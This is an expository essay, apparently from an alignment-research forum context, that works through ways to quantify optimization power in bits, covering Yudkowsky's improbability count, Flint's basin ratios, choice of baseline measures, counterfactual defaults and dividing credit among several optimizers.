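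|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits | 37.4 bits | −27.4 bits |
| 4 | 40 bits | 43.4 bits | −3.4 bits |
| 5 | 50 bits | 45.4 bits | 4.6 bits |

It takes five runs for the hypothesis to save more bits than it takes to state. Five is also the smallest number of runs that must repeat a state if they all land in the same four. A target set chosen to fit the outcomes can't give a net saving until an outcome repeats, because naming n different states out of 1,024 always takes at least as many bits as n runs can save by landing in them.

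A wide arbitrary target is even harder to justify. Naming 64 states takes about 341 bits and each landing saves only 4, so it takes 86 runs to make up for the description. A set with a short description takes far fewer. If the states are numbered from 0 to 1,023, "multiples of 256" picks out four of them, and each landing saves 8 bits. If that phrase takes 12 bits, two runs are enough. The length of a phrase depends on the language, so the observer's sense of a natural class still matters, but the observer now has to state it as a number of bits.

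These figures assume that the system never misses. If it starts at random, only a quarter of the runs reach the target, and the listener's code has to allow for failures. A hit saves 6 bits, the basin ratio, and a miss adds about 0.4. The average saving is 1.19 bits per run, the divergence calculated in the previous section, so it takes about 30 runs to save the bits needed to specify an arbitrary target of four states. This is why Yudkowsky's message has to include the power of the supposed mind as well as its goal.

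A shorter message is not enough on its own, because Yudkowsky also requires that there be no better description that avoids talk of optimization. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it "wants" to come up heads adds nothing. In an example from the comments under his post, the task is to output 10 million bits with no two neighbours the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, and the target takes one short sentence to name. Naming it greatly shortens the message after a single run, but "the digits alternate" shortens it just as much without mentioning a goal. In his reply, Yudkowsky allowed that with only one problem, stating the goal may not compress the message much compared with stating the output.

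Yudkowsky expects describing a system by its goals to be more useful when we can disturb the system in ways that spoil our predictions of its intermediate steps but not our prediction of a narrow final outcome. This is close to Flint's test of robustness. For Yudkowsky, however, the usefulness of goals depends partly on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human brain step by step and have no use for the human's goals.

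### "At least as good" as evidence

The commenter who denied that the improbability count is a weight of evidence compared it to a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing special is going on. Both are tail probabilities. Evidence depends instead on a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

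For one kind of optimizer, the improbability count and the evidence agree. Suppose the optimizer always lands in some target T and hits each state in T with the probability chance would give it if restricted to T. Every state in T is then 1 ÷ P(T) times as probable with the optimizer as without it, and the logarithm of that factor is the improbability count for an outcome at the threshold of T. But a single outcome is compatible with many thresholds. If the best of the four ranked states comes up, the target might have been that state alone, the best two, the best three or all four, and the evidence would be 10, 9, 8.4 or 8 bits. The count sets the threshold at the achieved outcome, so it always equals the highest of these values, which is the evidence for a hypothesis fitted to the result.

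The commenter accepted that the count would work if an optimizer were equally likely to achieve any number of bits. A short calculation supports this, up to a constant. By chance alone, an outcome on a continuous scale scores between b and b + 1 bits with probability 1 in 2ᵇ⁺¹. If the optimizer is equally likely to score in any of the 16 one-bit intervals from 0 to 16, the likelihood ratio is 2ᵇ⁺¹ ÷ 16, or b − 3 bits of evidence for an optimizer. An outcome of just over 10 bits therefore gives 7 bits of evidence for an optimizer, and one of just over 1 bit gives 2 bits against. The 3 bits are subtracted because we don't know beforehand how well the optimizer will do.

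The objection matters a lot for inferring an optimizer from a single impressive result, but not for ranking outcomes. Fixing the target in advance as a yes-or-no set removes the problem with the tail, because "the system hit the target" is then the same event under both hypotheses. The inference still requires knowing how often the optimizer would hit the target.

Yudkowsky's message-length test already addresses the objection, because it counts the bits needed to specify the exact state in which each run ended. The 8 bits saved per run are the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, 1 in 4 against 1 in 1,024. The 35.4 bits needed to name the target act as a prior, giving the hypothesis initial odds of about 1 in 45.5 billion.

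## Volume, coordinates and prior knowledge as baselines

Even with a fixed target, neither count can be computed until someone chooses a measure. *Measuring Optimization Power* allows plain counting when there are finitely many outcomes, and otherwise requires only some measure that describes the "unoptimized probabilities". Counting amounts to using a uniform distribution over states. The usual argument for this is that an observer with no reason to expect one state more than another has no reason to give them different probabilities.

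The argument needs a list of states, but there can be more than one. Three coin tosses have eight possible sequences but only four possible numbers of heads. Getting all heads scores 3 bits if the sequences are equally likely and 2 bits if the numbers of heads are. Anyone who knows how coins behave will choose the sequences, but then that knowledge, rather than ignorance, justifies the uniform distribution.

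### Speed or energy

The problem is worse for continuous quantities. Suppose an automatic brake slows every car to a quarter of its top speed or less. Let the state x be a car's speed as a fraction of its top speed. The basin is the whole interval from 0 to 1, and the target runs from 0 to 1/4. Measured by length, the basin ratio is log₂ (1 ÷ ¼), or 2 bits.

An engineer might instead record the car's kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of its speed. The basin still runs from 0 to 1, but the target now runs from 0 to 1/16, so the basin ratio is 4 bits, even though the cars and the brake haven't changed. Cubing the speed would give 6 bits, taking its square root would give 1, and other coordinates could give any positive number. The ratio changes only when the new coordinate stretches some parts of the range more than others. Switching from kilometres to miles doesn't change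 it, because both lengths are multiplied by the same factor.

A probability measure avoids this if it stays attached to the states. If speeds are uniformly distributed, one car in four starts at or below a quarter of its top speed. Those cars have at most a sixteenth of the maximum energy, so the target still has a probability of 1/4 and the ratio is still 2 bits, although low energies are now more common than high ones. Altair makes this point in a footnote to his draft introduction. Stretching or shrinking the axis without changing the order of the states does not change the probability of "at least this good".

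So the observers who get 2 and 4 bits disagree about what fraction of the cars start out slow. The first expects a quarter, and the second expects a sixteenth. They could settle this by watching traffic, but not by changing notation.

Entropy doesn't settle the choice of baseline either. Differential entropy, its usual extension to continuous quantities, is log₂ of the interval's length for a uniform distribution on an interval. In the speed coordinate, the basin has 0 bits and the target has −2, which gives the right difference. In the energy coordinate, the target has −4 bits. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the same in every coordinate, but only because it compares two distributions that someone has already specified.

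### The square-root program in full

Flint's program in *The ground of optimization* has a single number as its state, so one can work out its basin exactly. With his step size of 0.001, each step replaces the estimate x as follows:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2) = x(1.008 − 0.004x²)

The factor in brackets determines how the estimate moves. If x² is below 2, the factor is slightly above 1 and the estimate moves away from zero, towards a root. If x² is between 2 and 502, the factor is between −1 and 1, so the estimate moves closer to zero, sometimes changing sign. At x² = 502 (x ≈ ±22.405), the factor is exactly −1 and the estimate alternates between those two values forever. If x starts farther from zero than that, the estimate moves ever farther away. For example, starting at 23 gives −25.5, 40.5, −225 and then about 45,000.

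Within these limits, nearly every start leads to a root, though not always the nearer one. A start at 20 goes to −11.8 and settles at −√2. A start at 22 goes to −20.4, then 13.5, then 3.8, and settles at the positive root. The exceptions are zero, where the slope is zero, and the starts that land exactly on zero after one or more steps. Those starts are about ±15.87, ±21.00, ±22.12 and so on, and they get closer together towards the limits. The exceptions are infinitely many isolated points with a total length of zero.

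If either root counts as a success, the basin is therefore 44.81 long. With a tolerance of 0.01 on each side of each root, the target consists of two intervals of length 0.02:

basin ratio = log₂ (44.81 ÷ 0.04) ≈ 10.1 bits

Halving the tolerance halves the target and adds one bit. The earlier figure of 34 bits used the program's stopping rule, which amounts to a tolerance of about 0.6 billionths. If only the exact roots count, the target has length zero and the ratio is infinite. No run reaches an exact root, because the square root of two is irrational and the computer's number format holds only rational numbers.

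Flint describes the starting configurations as the floating-point numbers the computer can represent, which suggests counting them instead of measuring length. In Python's usual 64-bit format, these numbers are much denser near zero, with as many between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4. Counting them therefore makes the stopping rule matter a great deal. The program stops where the function is nearly flat, which happens around zero as well as around the roots, so any start within 1.25 billionths of zero makes it stop at once with the wrong answer.

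By length this zone is negligible, but it contains about 49% of all the finite numbers in the format. Another 50% lie beyond the limits and run away. Only about 1.7% lead to a root. With the tolerance still at 0.01, the two measures give these scores:

| | Length | Count of representable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Basin ratio | 10.1 bits | 10.7 bits |
| Starting cost | 1,019.5 bits | 5.9 bits |
| Whole-space count at the edge of the tolerance | 1,029.6 bits | 16.6 bits |

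Measured by length, the number of bits needed to start in the basin is very large because the format extends to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, and almost all of that length lies outside the basin. The basin ratios are close only by coincidence. A format with finer spacing near zero would not change the basin ratio, because the program never leaves the zone around zero, but would raise the number of bits needed to start in the basin.

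### Exact targets and infinite basins

A reader asked Altair how his measure applies to events of probability zero, such as drawing one particular real number. Altair replied that the bits are calculated from the probability of all outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, which is positive for every outcome on a continuous scale except the best. Hitting the best point exactly scores infinitely many bits, and he accepted this as a fair description of how surprising it would be. The answer is consistent, but it gives no way to compare two systems that both hit their best point unless one states a tolerance.

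An infinite basin causes the opposite problem. A much older method for finding the square root of 2 repeatedly replaces the estimate x with the average of x and 2/x, and it converges from every positive start. Its basin therefore has infinite length, and the ratio of basin length to target length is infinite at any tolerance. A uniform probability distribution can't replace length here, because none exists on an infinite line. Intervals of equal length would need equal probabilities, and infinitely many equal numbers can't add up to 1.

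The distribution of starting points has to thin out somewhere, and the score depends on where. If starting points follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, landing within 0.01 of the root scores 7.7 bits. With the same method and tolerance but a mean of 100, it scores 12.3 bits.

Rankings with no best outcome have this problem too. Suppose the outcomes are the positive whole numbers, higher is better, and a process reaches one million. Counting outcomes gives 0 bits, because infinitely many are better and only finitely many are worse. The process scores about 20 bits if the baseline probability of reaching at least n is 1/n, but 999,999 bits if that probability halves each time n increases by 1.

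DragonGod points out in *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* that an interval around the root contains as many real numbers as the whole positive line, so counting doesn't work in such cases. A commenter on the post suggested numerosity, a way of sizing infinite sets in which a part is always smaller than the whole. Numerosity makes the target smaller than the basin, but it still depends on the coordinate. In the brake example, squaring the speeds changes the target from [0, 1/4] to [0, 1/16], which has a smaller numerosity because it is only part of the old target, while the basin stays the same.

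DragonGod's other objection, that a basin may be less probable than its target, applies only when part of the target lies outside the basin. DragonGod's formal definition treats the two as separate sets, so it must also require the basin to be at least as probable as the target. Flint's tree example doesn't need this requirement because its basin includes the fully grown trees.

### What the observer already knows

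Altair treats the baseline as a description of an observer's beliefs. An observer who knows nothing gives all states equal probability, while one who knows some facts uses the maximum-entropy distribution, the most spread-out distribution that agrees with them.

For example, number the eight ranked outcomes from 0 (worst) to 7 (best) and suppose that the observer knows only their long-run average. If the average is 3.5, the maximum-entropy distribution is uniform, and the second-best outcome scores 2 bits. If the average is 5, each outcome is about 1.37 times as probable as the one below it. The top two have a combined probability of 0.51, so the second best scores just under 1 bit.

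Altair concludes that the more an observer assumes about a system, the less surprising any optimized outcome becomes. This is true in most cases of interest, where the observer learns how the system succeeds, but not in all. If the known average is 2, the top two outcomes have a combined probability of only 0.077, so the second best scores 3.7 bits. Further constraints can never raise the entropy, which is the average surprisal of the exact outcome. It falls from 3 bits to about 2.7 whether the known average is 5 or 2.

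Maximum entropy still has the coordinate problem. Without any facts about the system, maximizing differential entropy over speeds gives a uniform distribution of speeds, while maximizing it over energies gives a uniform distribution of energies. The observer therefore has to choose a measure before applying the method.

Altair illustrates the role of knowledge with an imaginary planet called Dynasys. Fog hides its surface, and a large number of simple probes land all over it. The planet is covered in huge craters, so the probes roll far from where they land and gather in clusters. This surprises an observer who expects probes to stay roughly where they land, but not one who knows about the craters.

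Suppose a crater has a radius of 1 kilometre and success means ending within 10 metres of its centre. One observer expects the probe to come to rest anywhere in the crater with equal probability, so success has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and scores 13.3 bits. A second observer knows that the probe will roll to the bottom of a dip but thinks the dip is equally likely to be in any of 16 places, so success scores 4 bits. A third observer has a map showing where the dip is, so success scores 0 bits.

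The basin ratio behaves differently because its measure applies to starting positions. By area it is 13.3 bits, and learning the crater's shape doesn't reduce it, since finding the basin already requires knowing that shape. Learning where the probe landed does change it. If tracking data show only that the probe landed within 100 metres of the centre, the target has a starting probability of 1 in 100 and the ratio falls to 6.6 bits. If they show that it landed outside the target, the starting probability is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. The measure in a basin ratio should therefore describe a range of possible starts rather than the observer's best information about one particular run.

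Altair's rocket carrying samples also starts from Dynasys, and he considers three baselines for it. The samples could be anywhere in a volume of space that contains both planets, they could reach any outcome that releases the fuel's energy, or they could follow any orbit with that energy that passes through the launch site. He thinks there isn't always an objective choice among them.

The number of bits can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose Dynasys is 225 million kilometres from Earth, about the average distance of Mars, and any arrival within one Earth radius of the planet's centre counts as a success. If the sample is equally likely to be anywhere in a sphere centred on Dynasys and reaching to Earth, success is worth about 45 bits. If it leaves in a straight line in a random direction, success is worth about 32 bits. For an engineer who knows the design and expects it to work nine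 times in ten, success is worth about 0.15 bits.

Yudkowsky noticed a similar effect in how people judge solutions. People aren't impressed by a solution they find obvious, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard, because their own minds make it seem probable. He thought people in 2008 saw no progress in AI partly because they compared programs with what any human finds easy instead of with random noise. He didn't want to build the human standard into the definition, because that would first require describing a great deal about how humans search.

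In the comments he argued that if a known method reduces the score to zero, playing checkers requires no optimization at all, because a program could by then play provably correct checkers. He meant this consequence to be absurd, and some readers objected that it was. If the baseline includes enough knowledge, any predictable success scores 0 bits, however narrow the target.

In *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation*, DragonGod suggests that the baseline probability measure include every optimization process one doesn't want to count. To measure what AI systems contributed to a piece of research, for example, one would include the human researchers in the baseline. If a result has a probability of 1 in 2²⁰ by blind chance and 1 in 2⁸ with the humans alone, then 12 of its 20 bits are attributed to the humans and 8 to the AI systems.

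### Armstrong's objections and the word "work"

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong published a list of problems with Yudkowsky's measure. One of them, which he credited to a reader named Tim Tyler, concerns an agent whose goal is to print the smallest possible whole number. If the printer has room for ten digits, printing 0 scores about 33 bits, and if it has room for twenty, about 66. The score rises because the agent could have printed more numbers that are worse than 0, even though the task is no harder.

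Tyler's version of the complaint used prime numbers. Finding the smallest prime above a million scores about 30 bits if the allowed answers stop at a billion and about 40 if they stop at a trillion, although the answer is 1,000,003 in both cases.

Armstrong also noted that the measure depends on an agent's circumstances and goals. For example, an idiot king scores higher than a brilliant peasant. He accepted this, since he wanted to know how powerful a system actually is. He was less happy that a system scores higher if it wants to compose a brilliant sonnet than if it wants to do so while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy, although the second goal plausibly makes it more dangerous. A commenter replied that the second goal is a smaller target and so needs more bits. That is true if the system achieves the goal, but Armstrong was thinking of a system that can't get to Andromeda.

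His most technical objection concerns gambles. With the same eight equally likely outcomes, a system that has a 50% chance of the best (3 bits) and a 50% chance of the fourth best (1 bit) averages 2 bits, the same as the second-best outcome. If the best outcome is worth ten trillion units of utility and the others only a few, the gamble is far better than the second best. If the second best is also worth almost ten trillion, the gamble is far worse. The individual outcomes have the same scores in both cases, so no rule can calculate the gamble's value from those scores alone.

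Treating every gamble as an outcome in its own right changes the other scores. With only two equally likely outcomes, good and bad, getting the good one scores 1 bit. If the outcome space also includes every gamble between them, and the baseline is spread evenly over the chance of the good outcome from 0 to 1, then a 50% chance scores 1 bit, a 75% chance scores 2, and certainty scores infinitely many. Armstrong found the same infinity with eight outcomes and concluded that one has to decide at the start whether the space includes gambles.

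DragonGod thinks calling the quantity "work" instead of "power" seems to answer Armstrong's objections. It does answer the one about the king and the peasant, because people don't measure strength by the amount of work done. Moving a large stone takes the same work whether a strong man moves it or a weak man moves it with a crane.

For the printer, the reply needs more than a new name, and DragonGod's formula supplies the rest by defining work as a comparison between a starting state and a final state. If the number is 1,000 at the start and 0 at the end, 1,001 numbers are at least as good as the first and only one is as good as the second. The work is log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits, whether the printer has ten digits or twenty, because the size of the space cancels. If the agent can correct any number the printer can hold, the basin ratio still grows from 33 bits to 66, but this reflects a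 real increase in the number of starting points it can correct. Renaming doesn't help with gambles, which still need a measure of their own.

A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 post that asked whether any fully defined and agreed measure existed, had also called Yudkowsky's attempt a not-very-useful concept with misleading terminology. A reply defended it, saying it already implicitly includes resources such as memory and computing time. The research group Dovetail now reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time and speaks of bits only when the state space has a probability measure.

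### Is there a baseline for everyone?

DragonGod doesn't expect to find a measure of optimization that is independent of the chosen space and its probabilities. But some choices are less arbitrary than others. A fair roulette wheel looks the same after any rotation, and only one probability distribution over its angles is also unchanged by every rotation. The symmetry belongs to the wheel, so any two observers who examine it should agree on that distribution. For the probes on Dynasys, one could record where a thousand of them land and use those frequencies as probabilities. Others could check the frequencies, but they would apply only to probes launched in the same way.

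The universal prior is a more ambitious proposal. It gives each outcome a probability of roughly 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, so simple outcomes are likely by default. Printing 0 scores only a few bits on either of Armstrong's printers, since the program is short in both cases. Two observers who use different programming languages get counts that differ by at most a constant, which is the kind of agreement Flint's commenter hoped for. But no algorithm can compute these probabilities exactly, and the constant could easily exceed the 10 bits of the square-root program.

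Observers can also use different measures and still get similar scores. If the probabilities they give to any set differ by a factor of at most 4, their whole-space counts differ by at most 2 bits and their log basin ratios by at most 4 bits. Those differences would change a score of 34 bits only slightly, but could account for all of a score of 2 bits. The difference between the speed and energy baselines has no such limit. For a target from 0 to 1/1,024 of top speed, the speed baseline gives 10 bits and the energy baseline gives 20, and the gap grows as the target shrinks.

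Two other candidate baselines come from the system's dynamics rather than its description. One is the volume that classical mechanics conserves. The other is the default distribution in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which can represent what we expect to happen if we don't act.

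## What would have happened without the optimizer

A counterfactual baseline is the distribution of outcomes that would occur if the optimizer were absent or did nothing, leaving the system to follow its passive dynamics. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the forum user mattmacdermott calls this baseline the default distribution. The default distribution can also describe the outcomes we expect after some default action.

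A comment beneath the post gives the example of a robot that tidies rooms. Its builder thinks that without the robot, the room has only a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy. The robot tidies the room, so it scores log₂ 2,048, or 11 bits.

A counterfactual baseline avoids some absurd scores that come from counting all outcomes equally. Another commenter imagined a ranking in which the top outcome is that the laws of physics hold, followed by a huge number of ways they could break. If there are a million such ways, equal counting gives a stone about 20 bits for leaving physics intact. The counterfactual baseline gives it 0, because physics would have held without the stone.

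Garrett Baker objected in the same discussion that these measures make an optimizer's score fall as we learn how it works, until nothing counts as an optimizer to someone who knows everything. The reply used the example of the tidying robot. The baseline describes the room without the robot, so learning about the robot doesn't change the baseline, and becoming surer that the room would stay untidy raises the score. A later comment suggested replacing the imagined world with a controlled experiment, in which you record what happens to a messy room with the robot, then set up the same room again and record what happens without it.

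The reply answers Baker's objection as he put it, but one pair of runs doesn't produce a number, only one tidy room and one untidy room. Measuring a chance of 1 in 2,048 would require leaving alone thousands of rooms that are messy in different ways. If the dynamics are deterministic and we know the exact starting state, the default probability of a tidy room is either 0 or 1, so the robot's success counts as infinitely many bits or none. The count therefore needs a range of starting states, just as the basin ratio does.

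### Rankings, utilities and the default

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares three ways to score an action against the default. The first is Yudkowsky's count, averaged over the outcomes the action might produce.

The second measure uses utilities, with the worst outcome set to zero. It is minus log₂ of the share of the default's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the achieved one. Suppose three outcomes with utilities 10, 9 and 0 are equally likely by default. The best outcome contributes 10/19 of the expected utility, so achieving it scores log₂(19/10), or 0.93 bits.

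The post rejects this measure because it depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome never happens. It claims that adding an imaginary catastrophe with probability zero can make the score arbitrarily low, but the catastrophe raises the score. If the catastrophe is worth minus one million, the three real outcomes are all about a million units above it. Each then accounts for about a third of the total, and the best scores 1.58 bits, the same as in Yudkowsky's count. The catastrophe therefore makes the score depend on the order of the outcomes and not on how far apart their utilities are.

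A more basic fault is that the second-worst outcome always scores 0 bits, because the worst outcome adds nothing to the total. With three outcomes, the second best is also the second worst, so it gets 0 bits however close it comes to the best, and the measure doesn't do what it was designed for. One commenter suggested counting utility from the default instead of from the worst outcome, but the default's expected gain over itself is zero, so calculating the share would involve dividing by zero.

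The third measure comes from John Wentworth, who showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the average length of a message describing the outcome, if the code gives better outcomes shorter messages. With base-2 logarithms, each extra unit of utility saves one bit, so an action's advantage over the default in bits equals the expected utility it adds. But the unit of utility is arbitrary, so doubling every utility doubles the number of bits without changing the preferences.

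A sequel in August 2023 stated formal conditions for a better measure:

- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility scores more than one with lower expected utility.
- The score doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of the utilities.
- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities don't make the score jump.
- Choosing between two actions at random scores the average of their scores.

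Only one family of measures meets all of these conditions. Each measure in it divides the gain in expected utility over the default by some unit, such as the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. The default then mainly sets the zero point, and the result is a rescaled expected utility with no natural connection to bits.

Yudkowsky's count fails several of the conditions. Suppose three outcomes are worth 4, 3 and 0 and are equally likely by default. An action that always gets the outcome worth 3 scores 0.58 bits. An action that gets the outcome worth 4 half the time and the one worth 0 half the time scores 0.79 bits on average, although its expected utility is only 2, compared with 3 for the first action.

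### Credit as a ratio of two basins

With a yes-or-no target, we can compare the optimizer with the default without assigning utilities. Let B₁ be the basin with the optimizer present and B₀ the basin under the passive dynamics, for the same target T, measure m and time limit. A random start succeeds with probability m(B₁) in the first case and m(B₀) in the second. The optimizer's credit is the log of the factor by which it raises the chance of success:

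credit = log₂ [m(B₁) ÷ m(B₀)]

The optimizer's credit is log(B/B₀), where B and B₀ are the measures of the starting states that reach the target with and without the optimizer. This equals the basin ratio with the optimizer minus the basin ratio without it, because the target's measure, T, cancels. If nothing would move without the optimizer, only starts already in the target succeed by default, so B₀ equals T and the credit is the ordinary basin ratio, log(B/T). The credit can be larger than the basin ratio if the system would leave its target without help, as water may leave a bottle without a cap.

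Flint's ball in a valley, from *The ground of optimization*, shows how the credit works. His robot deals with barriers that someone adds later, so it doesn't enlarge the basin. Suppose instead that the barriers are there from the start, so the robot's help does enlarge it. The following counts are hypothetical. The ball has 1,024 equally likely placements, 4 of them at the bottom. Gravity alone brings it to the bottom from 256 placements, including those 4. From another 256, barriers block the ball, but the robot can lift it over them. From the remaining 512, the ball never reaches the bottom, even with the robot.

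| | Placements that succeed | Basin ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | 4 | 0 bits |
| Gravity alone | 256 | 6 bits |
| Gravity and robot | 512 | 7 bits |

The robot's credit is log₂ (512 ÷ 256), or 1 bit. Measured against gravity alone, the improbability of a success is log₂ (1,024 ÷ 256), or 2 bits. The second figure is 1 bit higher because only half of the placements succeed even with the robot.

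The sequel's result doesn't apply to the credit, because the credit doesn't meet the condition about averages. If the robot's owner flips a coin to decide whether to switch it on, the chance of success is 3/8. The credit is then log₂ (3/8 ÷ 1/4), or 0.58 bits, rather than 0.5, the average of 0 and 1. Giving up that condition seems a minor loss, since it fails only because of the logarithm, and the chance of success itself still averages in the usual way.

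Scott Garrabrant suggested another measure that drops the same condition. It scores an action by the smallest change to the default distribution, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, that would do at least as well. Large changes that don't improve the result add nothing to the score. When the divergence is averaged over the default's outcomes, as in the sequel, the robot scores about 0.19 bits.

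### The ceiling on credit

A basin can't be larger than the whole space, so the credit can't exceed log₂ [1 ÷ m(B₀)]. Gravity alone reaches the target from a quarter of the placements, so the credit for any robot is at most 2 bits. If the default succeeds 99% of the time, the credit for an optimizer that also succeeds in the remaining 1% of cases is only log₂ (1 ÷ 0.99), or about 0.014 bits.

This seems unfair to a safety device, whose whole purpose is to prevent rare failures. One alternative is to count the reduction in failures:

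failure credit = log₂ [(1 − m(B₀)) ÷ (1 − m(B₁))]

| Chance of success without → with the optimizer | Credit | Failure credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million → 2 in a million | 1 bit | 0.0000014 bits |
| 25% → 50% | 1 bit | 0.58 bits |
| 50% → 100% | 1 bit | infinite |
| 99% → 99.99% | 0.014 bits | 6.6 bits |

Whether the ceiling is a defect depends on what we want to know. The credit measures how strongly a success suggests that the optimizer was at work. If a room would be tidy 99 times in 100 without the robot, finding it tidy is almost no evidence that the robot did anything, so 0.014 bits is the right answer. Failure credit instead measures how strongly a failure suggests that the optimizer was missing.

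Neither measures how useful the optimizer is. Success credit is the same for the first and third rows of the table, although the third adds half a million times as much probability of success. Failure credit has the opposite weakness, because it is almost zero for doubling a tiny chance of success. Adding the two gives the change in the log odds of success. Flint's robot improves the odds from 1:3 to 1:1, a gain of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The sum treats success and failure alike, but if the optimizer never fails, it is infinite unless the default never fails either.

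Garrabrant's measure also becomes infinite for a robot that never fails. Averaging the divergence over the new distribution instead of the default restores the ceiling of 2 bits. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* preferred to give up bits when utilities matter and suggested, among other things, a linear scale on which the default scores 0 and the highest possible utility scores 1. With a yes-or-no target, this score is the share of failures that the optimizer removes. Flint's robot scores 1/3, and a device that eliminates the last 1% of failures scores 1. This seems the most useful of these scales for safety devices.

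A low ceiling may also mean that the target is too easy. Suppose a room without a thermostat is between 15 and 25 degrees 99% of the time, but within a tenth of a degree of 20 only 1% of the time. A thermostat that always meets both targets achieves 0.014 bits of optimization for the first and 6.6 for the second.

### Which default action?

The baseline depends on what replaces the working robot. Suppose again that 256 placements succeed under gravity alone. If the robot is switched off but still standing on the slope, it might block the ball from 64 of them and leave 192. If it moves at random, it might knock the ball off course so often that only 128 placements succeed on average.

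| Default | Placements that succeed | Robot's credit |
|---|---|---|
| No robot in the valley | 256 | 1 bit |
| Robot switched off on the slope | 192 | 1.4 bits |
| Robot moving at random | 128 | 2 bits |

Someone deciding whether to buy the robot needs the first number, and someone deciding whether to switch on a robot they already own needs the second. The third shows how much depends on the robot choosing its movements well rather than just moving.

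The time limit also matters, because an optimizer may only speed up something that would happen anyway. If the robot finishes within ten seconds, and gravity alone would have brought the ball down from only 64 placements by then, the robot's credit at ten seconds is 3 bits. After a minute, gravity alone would have brought the ball down from all 256, so the credit is 1 bit.

One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that finding the right default was "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a default distribution has to include this difference before we can use it to score anyone for getting one. The commenter worried that this makes the difficulty of the task an assumption, when difficulty was close to what the measure was meant to find. The problem is serious when the default is a guess, but less so for the ball, because we can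 remove the robot and count how often the ball still reaches the bottom. Even then, the experimenter has to choose between the three defaults in the table.

### How much of the system to remove

Removing an optimizer requires knowing where it is. *Optimizer*, a page in Dovetail's wiki, describes a test for systems whose states have separate regions. If two states differ only in one region, and the system optimizes from one but not the other, that is good evidence that the region is responsible. In Flint's example, scrambling the robot's memory would stop the ball from getting over the barriers, but scrambling a patch of grass would not.

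According to the page, a region may stop being an optimizer when it is moved or its surroundings change. The robot's 1 bit therefore depends on this valley. In a valley without barriers, gravity alone might succeed from every placement where the robot could help, and the robot's credit would then be 0 bits.

Flint's remark that a robot brings new weaknesses also affects the credit, if the configuration space includes the contents of its memory. Suppose the robot works in half of its possible memory states, does nothing in a quarter, and tries to keep the ball away from the bottom in the last quarter, always successfully. The average number of successful placements is then:

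½ × 512 + ¼ × 256 + ¼ × 0 = 320

Gravity alone accounts for 256, so the credit is log₂ (320 ÷ 256), or about 0.32 bits. If most memory states reversed the robot's goal, the credit would be negative. An engineer who knows that the memory is intact can leave out the damaged states, which brings the credit back to 1 bit. Someone who wants to know how the robot would cope with damage should include them.

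### Several optimizers at once

When optimizers join a system one after another, the bits credited to each add up to the total. Adding gravity to a motionless ball accounts for 6 bits, and then adding the robot accounts for 1, which gives the 7 bits of the basin ratio. Gravity comes first because it would be there anyway, but there may be no natural order for two robots.

The next table again starts with 256 placements from which gravity alone is enough. In the first case, both robots can lift the ball over the same barriers. In the second, each robot can lift it over different barriers. In the third, the robots can lift the ball only by working together.

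| | Placements with one robot | Placements with both | Credit for the robot added first | Credit for the robot added second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same barriers | 512 | 512 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Different barriers | 512 | 768 | 1 bit | 0.58 bits |
| Lifting takes both | 256 | 512 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The two robots are equally capable in every row, so their credits differ only because of the order. Even when they help with separate sets of 256 placements, the second gets less credit because it adds to a larger basin.

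DragonGod's *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* proposes building the other optimizers into the baseline. For Flint's ball, this means starting from the places where gravity would leave it. The ball is at the bottom with probability 1/4 and behind a barrier with probability 1/4. The robot succeeds in both cases, so its basin has probability 1/2 and the target has probability 1/4, and the log ratio is again 1 bit. This works only if the robot acts after the ball has stopped. A robot that has to catch the ball while it is rolling would get no credit, because the new baseline includes only balls that have stopped.

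The proposal scores each optimizer as if it were added last. In the earlier example of a research result worth 20 bits, putting the human researchers into the baseline left 8 bits for the AI systems and 12 for the humans. Suppose the AI systems alone would have had a 1 in 2⁵ chance of getting the result. Putting them into the baseline instead leaves 5 bits for the humans and 15 for the AI systems. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures the effect of adding the AI systems to the humans, while the second measures the effect of adding the humans to the AI systems.

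The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, removes the dependence on order by averaging over all possible orders. It gives the humans 8.5 bits and the AI systems 11.5, which add up to 20. But averaging loses information. Two robots that duplicate each other's work get half a bit each, and so do two robots that can only succeed together, even though removing one robot would lose nothing in the first case and the whole bit in the second.

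The test in *Optimizer* also fails when parts are redundant. The page mentions systems that still optimize when any one part changes, but not when any larger group of parts does. Two robots that work on the same barriers are an example. Disabling either one has no effect, so testing one region at a time identifies neither robot as an optimizer, although the pair contributes 1 bit.

### Engines that can't be separated

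Flint doubts that we can always find a part to remove. In *The ground of optimization*, he discusses Daniel Filan's puzzle about whether a person's liver is an optimizer with the goal of making money, since the person couldn't work to make money without it. Flint replies that this question has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump is its true engine of locomotion.

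The credit formula assigns bits of optimization even to a person's liver. Suppose a healthy person reaches some savings target from half of all starting situations, and a person without a liver reaches it from one in a million. The formula then credits the liver with log₂ 500,000, or about 19 bits. It would credit the heart and the lungs with about the same amount each. The three credits add up to about 57 bits, although removing all three organs would hardly reduce the chance of success more than removing one.

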